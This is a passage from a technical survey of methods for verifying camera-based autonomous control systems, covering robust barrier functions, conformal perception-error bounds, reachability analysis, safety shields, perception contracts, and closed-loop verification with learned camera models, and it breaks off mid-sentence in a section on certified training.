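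### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive in every safe state and negative elsewhere. The usual model of the system is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the system's own motion and u is the control input. The system stays safe if the controller always chooses an input with

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. L_f h is the part due to the system's own motion, and L_g h·u is the part due to the input. The function α is increasing and is zero at zero, so h may fall quickly when the system is well inside the safe set but cannot fall when it is at the edge.

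This condition requires the true state x. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the estimate x̂ instead and subtract the largest discrepancy that this can cause:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − ε(A + B + C‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

Here ε is the perception error bound, and A, B and C are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h. Each function's values at the estimated and true states differ by at most its constant times ε, so the new condition implies the original one. The term C‖u‖ discourages large inputs because, when an input's effect depends on the state, a larger input has a more uncertain effect. At every step, the controller solves a small convex optimisation problem to find the permitted input closest to the one it would otherwise choose.

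When the controller directly sets a slow vehicle's speed u, h can be the distance d to an obstacle. With α(h) = 0.5h, the original condition is u ≤ 0.5d. A and C are zero and B is 0.5, so the robust condition is u ≤ 0.5(d̂ − ε). If d̂ is 20 metres and ε is 2 metres, the speed limit falls from 10 to 9 metres per second. Like the braking car, the vehicle behaves as if the obstacle were two metres closer.

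If ε is too large, no input may satisfy the robust condition. Dean and colleagues prove that one always exists if, in every safe state,

ε < max{ ‖L_g h(x)‖ / (2C), (L_f h(x) + α(h(x))) / (2(A + B)) }.

The first term is large where the input has a strong effect, and the second is large where the system's own motion is already safe. An engineer can use this formula to calculate how accurate the perception module must be in each state. The formula can also guide data collection because, under the paper's model of learning errors, halving the tolerable error in a state requires at least four times as many training images from nearby states. However, the theorem puts no limit on the input, while real motors and brakes have limits.

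The tests used a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. In the first test, every pitch reading was too low by 0.2. An ordinary barrier function let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust version kept it inside. In the second test, a regression model trained on 800 camera images estimated position and pitch from such images, and the result was the same.

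These tests illustrate the method but are weak evidence for its guarantee. In the camera test, the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem does not cover that run. Dean and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between grid points, which can miss the steepest slope.

### A conformal bound for noisy sensors

The robust condition requires a value for ε. Yang, Pappas and colleagues obtain one in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* for sensors whose random noise has an unknown distribution. They lay a grid over the states, take many noisy readings at each grid state, and use conformal prediction to bound the error at that state. The bound for all states is the largest of these bounds plus (L_p·L_q + 1)·r, where r is the greatest distance from any state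 to the nearest grid state, and L_p and L_q are the Lipschitz constants of the sensor and the network. The added term is needed because moving a distance r from a grid state changes the true state by r and the estimate by at most L_p·L_q·r.

The controller holds each input constant until the next reading, while the system moves away from its last estimated state. Yang and colleagues therefore use a value Δ larger than the perception error bound in the robust condition and take the next reading after (Δ − bound)/F seconds, where F is the highest speed at which the state can change.

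They tested the method on a simulated tenth-scale racing car in a hallway 1.5 metres wide. A network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 laser distances. With a coverage target of 75%, the error bound was 0.34, and they set Δ to 0.35. Over 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car stayed safe 93% of the time, compared with 16% when it used an ordinary barrier function.

The proved guarantee is much weaker than this result. If each bound fails with probability α, the guaranteed probability of safety over m control intervals is (1 − α)^m. With α = 25%, it drops below 1% after 17 intervals. Because the car can move at about 1.4 metres per second, the gap of 0.01 between the bound and Δ covers at most 7 milliseconds of motion, so a 30-second run has over 4,000 intervals. To guarantee a 90% probability of safety for the whole run, α would have to be about 1 in 40,000, which requires at least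 40,000 readings at every grid state, but the entire calibration set had only 12,500.

A larger Δ would reduce the number of intervals but leave the car less room. Even with Δ = 0.35, the controller is designed to keep the estimated position within the middle 0.8 metres of the hallway.

### Bounds that depend on the state

A single bound on perception error has to cover the state where the error is largest, so the controller is too cautious in all the others, as in Yang and Rinard's road example.

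Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, measured the effect of this on a closed loop. They used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. One network estimates the car's position from a blurred image, and another chooses the thrust from that estimate and the car's true speed. The position errors are much larger in some parts of the valley than in others.

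The method has five steps:

1. Run the system many times with the finished controller and record the true states and the errors.
2. Divide the possible positions into M regions.
3. For each run, find the largest error that occurred in each region.
4. Apply the conformal rule to these largest errors, at confidence level 1 − α/M, to get a bound for each region.
5. Compute the reachable sets, using each region's bound wherever a set overlaps that region.

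A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries to minimise the sum of w·0.9^t·η over all recorded states, where η is the error bound of the state's region, w is the share of recorded states in that region, and t is the time step. Early steps get more weight because their errors spread through the rest of the calculation. Of the 2,000 calibration runs, 500 were used to choose the regions and the other 1,500 to compute the bounds, because using the same runs for both would invalidate the conformal guarantee.

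The table gives the width of the largest reachable set over 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long.

| Bounds | 1 region | 3 regions | 5 regions | 7 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of equal size | 0.939 | 0.406 | 0.520 | 0.203 |
| Optimised, without time weighting | – | 0.225 | 0.167 | 0.145 |
| Optimised, with time weighting | – | 0.203 | 0.163 | 0.115 |

With a single bound, the reachable set covers more than half the track. With seven well-chosen regions, it is one-eighth as wide. The boundaries matter as well as the number of regions, since five equal regions give a wider set than three.

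Waite and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one whose bounds vary only with time, which gave a width of 0.225. This comparison somewhat favored the new method. The time-based method reached 0.177 with more tuning data in the December 2025 extension, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. State-dependent bounds therefore reduce the largest width by about 35%, rather than by half.

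Over all 90 steps, the widths of the reachable sets totaled 4.360 with seven regions and 5.508 with the best time-based bounds. At least four regions were needed to improve on the time-based method. Computing the sets took 256 hours with seven regions and 48 hours with the time-based bounds. When a reachable set crosses a region boundary, the tool has to split it and follow each branch separately.

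The extension also lets the regions have different failure probabilities α_i. This made no difference with seven regions (4.362) but helped slightly in most other cases.

On a simulated racing car with two-dimensional regions, the two methods gave almost the same results. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 square metres with state-dependent bounds and 2.469 with time-based ones, and the verified distances to the nearest wall were 21 and 20 centimetres respectively. Most of the error occurs near the corner. With a fixed throttle and similar starting positions, the car probably reaches the corner at about the same time in every run, so time predicts the error nearly as well as position does.

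The car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, which creates many branches. The extension merges similar branches to save time. With a limit of 500 branches per step, the computation took 336 hours and verified a wall distance of 21 centimetres. A limit of 100 cut the time to 109 hours and verified the same distance. A limit of 25 cut the time to 49 hours, but the verified distance fell to 9 centimetres.

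### Combining the confidence levels

By the union bound, the probability that at least one region's error bound fails is at most the sum of the α_i. For seven regions with a failure probability of 0.71% each, this probability is at most 5%, however the failures overlap. The true probability is lower if the same run tends to violate several bounds, which may be why 97.5% of the racing car's test runs stayed within the bounds when the target was 95%.

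The allowed failure probability does not need to be divided further across time steps, because each score is the largest error over a whole run. This greatly reduces the amount of calibration data needed. The table shows the smallest number of calibration runs that gives a finite bound at 95% confidence over 90 steps.

| Separate bounds for | Permitted failure probability per bound | Fewest runs |
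|---|---|---|
| The whole run, one region | 5% | 19 |
| The whole run, seven regions | 0.71% | 139 |
| Each time step, one region | 0.056% | 1,799 |
| Each time step, seven regions | 0.0079% | 12,599 |

The resulting 95% guarantee applies to a single run and falls to 60% over ten independent runs. It also applies only to the controller that produced the calibration runs, because the controller determines which states the system visits. An engineer who uses the bounds to improve the controller has to collect new runs afterwards. The grid bound of Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because it holds in every state, but it covers only one reading at a time.

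### Perception error as an adversary

Using a barrier function requires finding a suitable h, which may not exist for a given error bound. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents RoVer-CoRe, which computes the safe starting states directly for an existing controller.

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, counted as negative inside the failure set. The value V(x) is the smallest l that an adversary can force within the time limit when the system starts at x. If V(x) is positive, the start is safe. A solver computes V on a grid of states, working backwards from the time limit. At each point it needs

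min over e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e)),

where f now gives the system's motion for a state and a command, π is the controller, and e can be any perception error within the bound. The adversary chooses, at every moment, the error that makes the controller reduce V fastest.

For a simple controller, the solver can compute this minimum exactly. For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the controller can give for any estimate within the error bound, then assume the worst command in that range. The verifier suits this task because the controller takes a few numbers as input. The analysis represents the perception network only by its error bound.

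In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. The error bounds come from test images made in a flight simulator, and wider bounds cover a larger share of the observed errors. The original controller is provably safe with bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7% it can fail, but Lin and colleagues found other controller settings that remain safe. Each calculation took at most two seconds, so trying many settings takes little time.

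The figure of 99.68% applies to individual images and is not the probability that a journey is safe. If the camera took ten images per second and the errors were independent, about 47% of the 20-second journeys would contain at least one error outside the bounds. Most of these journeys would probably still be safe, because the proof assumes the worst possible error at every moment, but the analysis does not give the actual risk.

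The second case study is a lunar rover that drives in the dark at 1 metre per second. The bound on its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights, which reset the error but use a lot of energy. RoVer-CoRe computes how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state, and the rover switches them on only when that time runs out. Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations from every grid state with random errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states, because random errors seldom combine in the most harmful way.

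In a simpler rover example, the verification tool NNV found unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's. The gap grew with the time horizon because NNV enclosed its result in a box after every step and the excess accumulated. Another configuration of NNV might do better. RoVer-CoRe's main limitation is that it computes on a grid, so with 100 points per dimension, each additional state variable multiplies the work by 100. The grid solution is also approximate, so it may misclassify states very close to the boundary of the safe set.

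### Shields that consider several possible states

A shield restricts a controller to actions that are safe enough. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) builds one for a taxiing task with 15 states (five positions and three headings) and three actions. For each state and action, PRISM computes the lowest achievable probability of failure within five steps, assuming perfect perception from then on. The shield for perfect perception allows an action if this probability is at most λ.

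With a real network, the shield receives a conformal prediction set instead of a single state, and it allows only the actions that are safe enough in every state of the set. Suppose the set contains "far left, pointing left" and "far right, pointing right". The first state requires a right turn and the second a left turn, so the shield allows no action and the system needs a fallback, such as taking another image or stopping.

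Scarbro and colleagues compared the conformal shield with an ordinary shield that uses a single estimate, on a small simulated robot with a camera. At 95% coverage, the conformal shield made failure less likely and success more likely. At 99% and 99.5%, the prediction sets were so large that the robot often got stuck, and it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

These probabilities come from a model based on little data. The 825 test images average 55 per state, so a prediction set that never appeared for a state could still occur there about 5% of the time.

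The theory is also incomplete. For perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failure over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n if the system never gets stuck. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, this bound is 96% after 30 steps. They describe the conformal shield as locally safe but leave the proof for imperfect perception to future work. The proof is difficult because the calibration images come from a robot that acts at random, while a shielded robot visits different states.

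### Working backwards from safety

An engineer can start with the safety requirement instead of an error bound and work out which errors the system can tolerate. The braking car can tolerate some errors much larger than the 2-metre bound. It is safe if it starts braking by the time the true distance is 25 metres and then keeps braking. Its controller brakes when the estimate is 27 metres or less, so the estimate has to be at most 27 metres when the true distance is 25. At a true distance of 60 metres, any estimate is safe, since an underestimate only makes the car brake early.

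A perception contract expresses such a requirement as a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each true state x. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions for a set R of safe states:

- **Conformance:** in every state x in R, and in every environment under consideration, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** from every state x in R, the controller keeps the system in R if it acts on any estimate in M(x).

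Engineers can prove correctness, but they have to test conformance on data because conformance involves the camera and the network. According to Miao and colleagues, earlier work used such contracts to verify lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive the requirement automatically. They look for the weakest assumption, which every perception module that makes the system safe satisfies and every other one violates. For a system with finitely many states, the algorithm works as follows:

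1. Combine the models of the controller and the physical system, allow any estimate at every step, and mark each violation of the safety property as an error.
2. Work backwards from the errors, and mark every situation that can lead to one before the network has given another estimate.
3. Merge the situations that the observable events cannot distinguish. If any of them is an error, the merged situation is an error too.
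4. Permit all sequences of events that can never occur in the model.
5. Remove the errors. The remaining sequences form the assumption.

In a simple example, an aircraft can be in the left, centre or right band of a taxiway. The controller moves the aircraft one band to the right if the network reports "left", moves it one band to the left if the network reports "right", and keeps it in its band if the network reports "centre". The algorithm would find that the network must never report "right" in the left band or "left" in the right band. The other four mistakes are harmless on their own, because the next report can still correct the aircraft's course.

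This assumption mentions the true band, but a run-time monitor needs an assumption about the estimates alone, which the algorithm can also produce. Because the second assumption uses less information, it can never be more permissive than the first. For example, if the aircraft starts in the centre, the first report of "right" moves it to the left band, so the monitor must forbid a second "right". If wind sometimes cancels a move, the aircraft may still be in the centre after the first report, where a second "right" would be harmless, but the monitor has to forbid it anyway.

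### What a network verifier can check

Proving that the network never outputs "right" in the left band would require the set of all images that the camera can take there. Given that set, showing that no image in it receives the label "right" is an ordinary mathematical problem. But the verifier has no access to the true state, so someone has to supply the set. For a real taxiway, it would have to cover every kind of light and weather and every mark on the ground or the lens. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this check infeasible, and instead use the assumptions for monitoring and for training and testing networks.

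Labelled images allow a more limited check when there is no model of the camera. If an image is known to come from the left band, a verifier can try to prove that no image within a distance ε of it receives the label "right". This is easier than proving local robustness, because the prediction may switch between "left" and "centre". It also checks the property that matters for safety, but only within ε of the labelled images.

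### Correcting estimates at run time

During operation the true state is unknown, so the system cannot look up M(x). Miao and colleagues instead use M⁻¹(y), the set of all true states for which the contract permits the estimate y. They pick the riskiest state that is in both this set and R, and give the controller the estimate that a perfect perception module would produce there. If the estimated distance to an obstacle can be off by 2 metres and the estimate is 27 metres, the true distance is between 25 and 29 metres, so the controller receives 25. For the braking car, this is the same as adding 2 metres to the stopping margin.

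They prove that the corrected system stays in R if the network conforms to the contract and the measure of risk is monotonic, meaning that any command that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe. Monotonicity is plausible for the distance to the car in front but harder to satisfy for the position in a lane, because a car near the left edge and a car near the right edge need opposite steering commands.

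In practice, Miao and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, to predict the possible true states from an estimate, because they had no exact contract to reverse. The training and validation data were 5,000 pairs of states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving.

The test used a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. It covered three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, or 54 scenarios in all. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%), and these took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

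The predicted set contained the true state for only 91.2% of the test data, so the theorem's conformance condition does not hold. Miao and colleagues found violations of this condition in all 12 scenarios that remained unsafe. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same steering method, a version of the pure pursuit algorithm, while a simple kinematic controller was safe in every scenario after the correction. All three controllers used the same perception networks and correction, so some controllers apparently tolerate the remaining errors much better than others.

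## Verifying the camera, the network and the controller together

A perception error bound leaves out which images cause the errors and how the errors change as the vehicle moves. The alternative is to keep the images in the analysis. An engineer replaces the camera with a mathematical function g, which takes the true state s and, if needed, further inputs z for conditions such as the light, and returns an image. Together with the perception module p and the controller c, it forms a single function from the state to the command:

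u = c(p(g(s, z))).

If g consists of operations that a verifier can handle, the verifier can bound u for a whole set of states. Because g defines the images that a camera might take in each state, nobody has to list them. Akinwande and colleagues call such a function a perception surrogate. The proof applies to a closed loop in which g replaces the camera.

### One time step, and many

In their emergency-braking example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance d and the speed v. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a second one chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1 from this estimate and the true speed. Every 0.05 seconds, the state changes to

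d′ = d − 0.05·v and v′ = v − 0.05·(2.53 + 5.40·u).

Suppose the car is between 30.0 and 30.6 metres away and its speed is between 15.0 and 15.3 metres per second. One step of the analysis then runs as follows:

1. Bound every pixel of the images that g can produce for these distances and all permitted values of z.
2. Propagate the pixel ranges through the perception module to get a range of distance estimates.
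3. Propagate the estimates and speeds through the controller. Suppose this gives commands between 0.4 and 0.6.
4. Insert the ranges into the two equations. The new distance is between 29.23 and 29.85 metres, and the new speed is between 14.71 and 15.07 metres per second.

The result is a box that includes states the car cannot reach. Its most dangerous corner combines the shortest distance with the highest speed. To reach that corner, the car would have to start at 30.0 metres and brake the least. But if the controller brakes harder when the obstacle is closer, the weakest braking occurs only at 30.6 metres. The next step still starts from the whole box, so it also covers the images and commands for that corner.

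Even if the range of commands stayed 0.2 wide, the box would grow from 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second to about 3.3 metres by 2.5 metres per second within two seconds. It may grow faster, because a larger box produces more varied images, which lead to a wider range of commands.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* measures how much of the excess in the reachable sets comes from the images. For four simulated systems, it compares the computed sets with 4,096 sampled trajectories, then repeats the calculation with a sampled range of commands instead of the verifier's bounds. On average, bounding the camera model and the controller caused 67% to 78% of the excess, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The camera and controller's share was 36% to 62% for the smallest starting boxes and 83% to 96% for boxes ten times as wide.

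Tighter bounds take much longer to compute. On a 20-step braking problem, plain intervals took 0.13 seconds per starting box and gave a safety margin range 1.96 wide. A fast linear method took 1.9 seconds and narrowed the range to 0.62, while full CROWN took 98 seconds and narrowed it to 0.23. A full analysis needs thousands of such calculations, so the study uses the fast linear method.

### What closed-loop tools can handle without images

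Over-approximation is a problem even when the controller receives the state directly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition for tools that verify neural controllers in a closed loop. The round had four tools and 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance and a quadrotor. None of the benchmarks has image input. The controllers receive at most 12 numbers and have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

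All four tools proved the cruise-control benchmark safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. Their results differed more on the quadrotor benchmark, which has 12 state variables and 50 control steps. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the starting ranges a hundred times smaller.

Two benchmarks remain open in their full form. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole, and the controller acts 500 times during the ten seconds the property covers. CORA could prove the property only after each starting range was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit as it approaches its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set grew uncontrollably within 40 steps. Sasaki and colleagues attribute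 the difficulty of CartPole to its frequent control steps and that of the docking task to its nonlinear speed limit.

The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become much faster. A camera adds hundreds or thousands of pixels to each of these steps, so whether a proof is possible depends largely on the choice of camera model.

### Cameras built from geometry

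If a camera only has to show a runway, its model can be derived from geometry. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) writes an ideal pinhole camera as a ReLU network and sets the weights from the camera's parameters, without training. A ReLU network can represent only piecewise linear functions, but perspective projection divides by distance. The paper therefore describes the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway's edge lines appear in the image, which removes the division from the network.

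For each pixel, the network then checks whether an edge line crosses one of the pixel's four sides. As published, this check would miss a line that lies wholly inside one pixel, which could happen with a distant runway. The check needs 68 ReLUs per pixel and line, or about 35,000 for two lines in a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. The controller that receives these images has only two layers of 128 neurons.

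To prove safety, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the space of positions into 4,096 regions. For each region, they calculate how far the command may deviate from its value at the region's centre before the aircraft could become unsafe. A standard network verifier checks that the deviation stays within this limit. The verifier took 76 seconds per region on average, so checking every region in sequence would take about 86 hours.

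The method is elegant, but the example is easy. The proof covers 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. The command sets how fast the aircraft pitches up or down, and the proof allows it to deviate by 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second. The model also has no noise and shows only the runway's edges.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extends the geometric approach to scenes with several moving objects. The method splits the scene into objects, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and describes how each one rotates or shifts as the state changes. A specialised tool computes linear bounds on every pixel of each object. The method then layers the objects into one image and propagates the combined bounds through the controller.

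This approach avoids a weakness of ordinary robustness proofs, which limit how much each pixel can change. A slight rotation can change many pixels by a large amount, so the limit would have to be so wide that it excluded almost nothing. This approach instead represents the uncertainty as a small range of angles, and the pixels change together as the angle varies.

The method handles colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding one set of images at that size took 4 seconds for a single pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for the double pendulum. The reachable sets were useful for several steps but became looser over time, especially for the double pendulum's second arm. They also tended to be looser at higher resolutions, but each resolution had its own controller, which may partly explain the difference. The main restriction is that someone must divide the scene into known objects with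 known movements, which is much harder for a street than for a pendulum.

### Learned cameras

A neural network can learn to generate images without an explicit geometric model. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) describes such a network, from 2021 and 2022, for a taxiing aircraft. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, along with two latent inputs, and returns a greyscale image of 128 pixels. The latent inputs are numbers with no fixed meaning, and varying them can produce different images of the same state.

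The first generator was too large to verify easily, so the researchers trained a smaller network to imitate it. In the version that Akinwande and colleagues tested, the smaller network had 232,000 parameters, down from 2.8 million. The verifier has to account for every latent value in a chosen range, but nobody can tell which weather or lighting a given range represents.

Deterministic world models, introduced in December 2025, have no latent inputs. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, a network with about 31,000 parameters turns two state variables into a 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image. The network is trained to reproduce the pixels that most affect the controller, and to generate images that lead the controller to the same command as the real ones.

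For Mountain Car, a camera model that skipped the second part of the training had a slightly lower image error, but the car's simulated path deviated from the true one by 3.05% of the state range, compared with 0.07% for a model that had the full training. Similar images therefore do not guarantee similar behaviour. The disadvantage of the second part is that it fits the camera model to one controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller should probably retrain the model as well.

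With the same verifier, the deterministic model gave ranges for the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a GAN's. This comparison favours the deterministic model because the test systems treat the image as a function of the state alone, so any variation from the GAN's latent inputs is spurious. Outdoors, the light also varies, and a proof based on a model with one image per state does not cover that variation.

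The work also improves how the verifier divides the starting states. A box of states can remain undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe states, or because the computed bounds are too loose. The method uses 1,000 simulations to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe states. If that boundary runs through an undecided box, the method cuts the box there. For any other undecided box, it tries a cut along each state variable, simulates from the centre of each half, and chooses the variable for which the controller's commands differ most between the halves.

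This rule is useful for variables that the current image does not show, such as the cart's speed in CartPole, which affects the image only after the cart has moved. Within 800 seconds, the rule left 8% of the starting set undecided, compared with 22% when every variable was cut in half. On a braking problem with four variables, it still left 56% undecided.

Akinwande and colleagues restore the variation but give it a physical meaning. The stochastic world model in their colour experiment has one latent input, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the shapes in the image, and the latent input mainly changes their appearance. The model has 28,591 parameters, produces 32-by-32-pixel colour images, and trains in about 30 seconds.

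The proof allows the sun's height to change arbitrarily from one image to the next. It therefore covers impossible sequences, which loosens the bounds, but it also covers a drive that is dark throughout.

### The emergency-braking results

Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting states, which cover distances of 0 to 60 metres and speeds of 0 to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A cell is verified if the car provably stops before the obstacle from every state in the cell, whatever images the camera model produces. It is falsified if at least one simulated run from it ends in a collision, even if other states in the cell are safe. A cell is "resolved" if it is either verified or falsified.

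The older camera model is a greyscale GAN with 430,000 parameters. Cai, Fan and Bak published it in 2025 together with the previous best verifier.

| Camera model | Procedure | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Previous best | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | New | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | New | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

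The new procedure resolves every cell with the GAN, including the 38% of the state space that the previous verifier had left open. It found only one more cell with a collision, so nearly all the open cells were safe. Each open cell took about 16 minutes of computing, compared with less than 14 seconds for each cell that the previous verifier had already proved safe. The new times are for an Nvidia H100, but the hardware used for the earlier figure is unknown.

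More than a third of the cells are falsified, but this is little evidence about the perception module, because about 3,300 of these cells, by a hand calculation from the braking equations, contain starting states from which even full braking ends in a collision. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres from an obstacle, will hit it regardless of what its camera shows.

The procedure starts with the methods that need less computation. It simulates 5,000 random runs from each cell to look for collisions, then computes reachable sets step by step and splits difficult cells into smaller ones. This forward analysis verified 2,759 cells. For the remaining cells, the procedure treats several steps as one large function, which preserves the connections between the steps. This method takes more computation and verified only three more cells. Akinwande and colleagues do not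 yet know why it helped so little.

The other 3,774 cells needed a backward analysis, which computes all the states at an intermediate step from which a collision is still possible in the remaining time. If the forward set at that step contains none of these states, the car is safe. The forward set therefore has to stay tight for only part of the journey.

With colour images, the procedure has resolved 82% of the cells. It has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 remaining cells. With the GAN, the first 80% of the cells took 160 GPU-hours and the remaining 20% took 880. If the colour problem follows the same pattern, it will need about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

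The colour system is easier to verify than the original benchmark. The original camera model, a GAN with 3.9 million parameters, makes the verification problem too large for the memory of an H100 GPU. The original perception module has 1.7 million parameters and uses attention, which verifiers bound poorly. Akinwande and colleagues replaced this module with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, which raised the average distance error from 0.17 to 0.38 metres. In a separate test with a limit of 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the original module. They do not claim that their proofs are sound against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

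### How closely the modelled images match real ones

Each of these proofs covers only the images that its camera model can produce. The studies check in different ways how well these images match those from a real camera, but none of the proofs uses these measurements.

| Camera model | Images | Variation within one state | Check against other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway geometry | 16 × 16, black and white | None | None, the proof assumes an ideal camera |
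| GAN for taxiing | 8 × 16, greyscale | Two latent inputs | Share of training images that it can approximate |
| Moving objects | Up to 100 × 100, colour | None | None reported |
| Deterministic world model | 96 × 96, greyscale | None | Image, command and trajectory errors |
| Stochastic world model | 32 × 32, colour | Height of the sun | Image errors and structural similarity |

Katz evaluates the generator by recall, the share of real images it can reproduce to within a given deviation. Recall suits a safety proof because a missing image can invalidate the proof, while extra images only make it more cautious. But recall is measured on the generator's training images, and the proof does not cover the remaining deviation between real and generated images.

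The stochastic world model's colour images have a root-mean-square error of 0.118 on unseen simulated frames, on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 30 of 255 brightness steps), compared with 0.191 for the corresponding GAN. This comparison somewhat favours the world model, because it receives the correct height of the sun for each frame and was trained on the same set of simulated drives. The GAN's training images are not public and may show different scenes. The comparison is fairer on the taxiing images, where a world model has an error of 0.032 and a GAN of the same size has an error of 0.041.

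To cover these differences by letting every pixel deviate from the modelled image, an engineer would need a tolerance above 0.118, over a hundred times the 0.001 covered by the per-pixel guarantee of Jeary and colleagues. A tolerance that large would probably make the bounds on the braking command useless. It would also not cover rain, a dirty lens or another road, since the training and test frames all come from one simulated town.

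Differences between commands may be easier to allow for than differences between pixels. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* suggests a statistical bound on how far the real and modelled loops can diverge, but leaves it to future work. One option is to bound the difference between the commands computed from labelled images and from modelled ones, and widen the range of u by that bound at every step. The guarantee would then hold only with a chosen probability, and the reachable sets would grow. In the paper's braking system, the commands differ by 0.025 on average. Even if they never differed by more, allowing for this difference in both directions would widen the range of speeds by up to 1 metre per second over 20 steps, when the starting range is only 0.4 metres per second.

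## What training for verifiability costs in accuracy and gains in safety

The same verifier can compute tight bounds for one network and useless ones for another. An engineer who needs better bounds can therefore retrain the network instead of improving the verifier. But retraining for better bounds usually makes more of the network's predictions wrong, so a perception module that is easier to verify can make a robot less safe.

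### Checks that leave the network alone

The confidence check does not reduce accuracy, because temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. Checking mined rules does not reduce it either, because this only involves reading the neurons' values. Complete search can be run on an unmodified network, although it may run out of time. Randomised smoothing leaves the weights unchanged, but its majority vote over noisy inputs is often less accurate than the original prediction.

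Lipschitz and interval methods can also be applied to ordinarily trained networks, but they usually certify few inputs. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which ordinarily trained text classifiers labeled 87.2% of 2,500 documents correctly but interval bounds certified 0.0% of them.

Even a complete verifier can fail to certify a network that withstands attacks well. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained image classifiers on deliberately perturbed images and then tried to prove them robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier certified none of the first ten images. Because the sample is small, the true share of images it could certify within that limit could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, but proofs that slow would have little practical use.

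### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. Certified training aims to reduce the largest loss that any permitted disturbance can cause:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x′), y), where x′ ranges over all inputs with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, so both common approaches approximate it. Adversarial training searches for a harmful x′ with a series of gradient steps, called projected gradient descent (PGD). The loss it finds may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training instead uses a fast verifier to compute a lower bound on the margin between the true class and each rival. Inserting these bounds into the loss gives an upper bound on the true maximum.

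For two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)). Suppose the margin is 2 on the undisturbed image, PGD finds a disturbed image with a margin of 0.5, and the verifier can only prove that the margin stays above −1. The ordinary loss is then 0.13, the adversarial loss 0.47 and the verified loss 1.31. The true worst-case loss is between 0.47 and 1.31.

GloRo training applies this idea to Lipschitz certificates. It adds an extra class that means "not certified", whose score is the highest value of

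rival's score + ε × L

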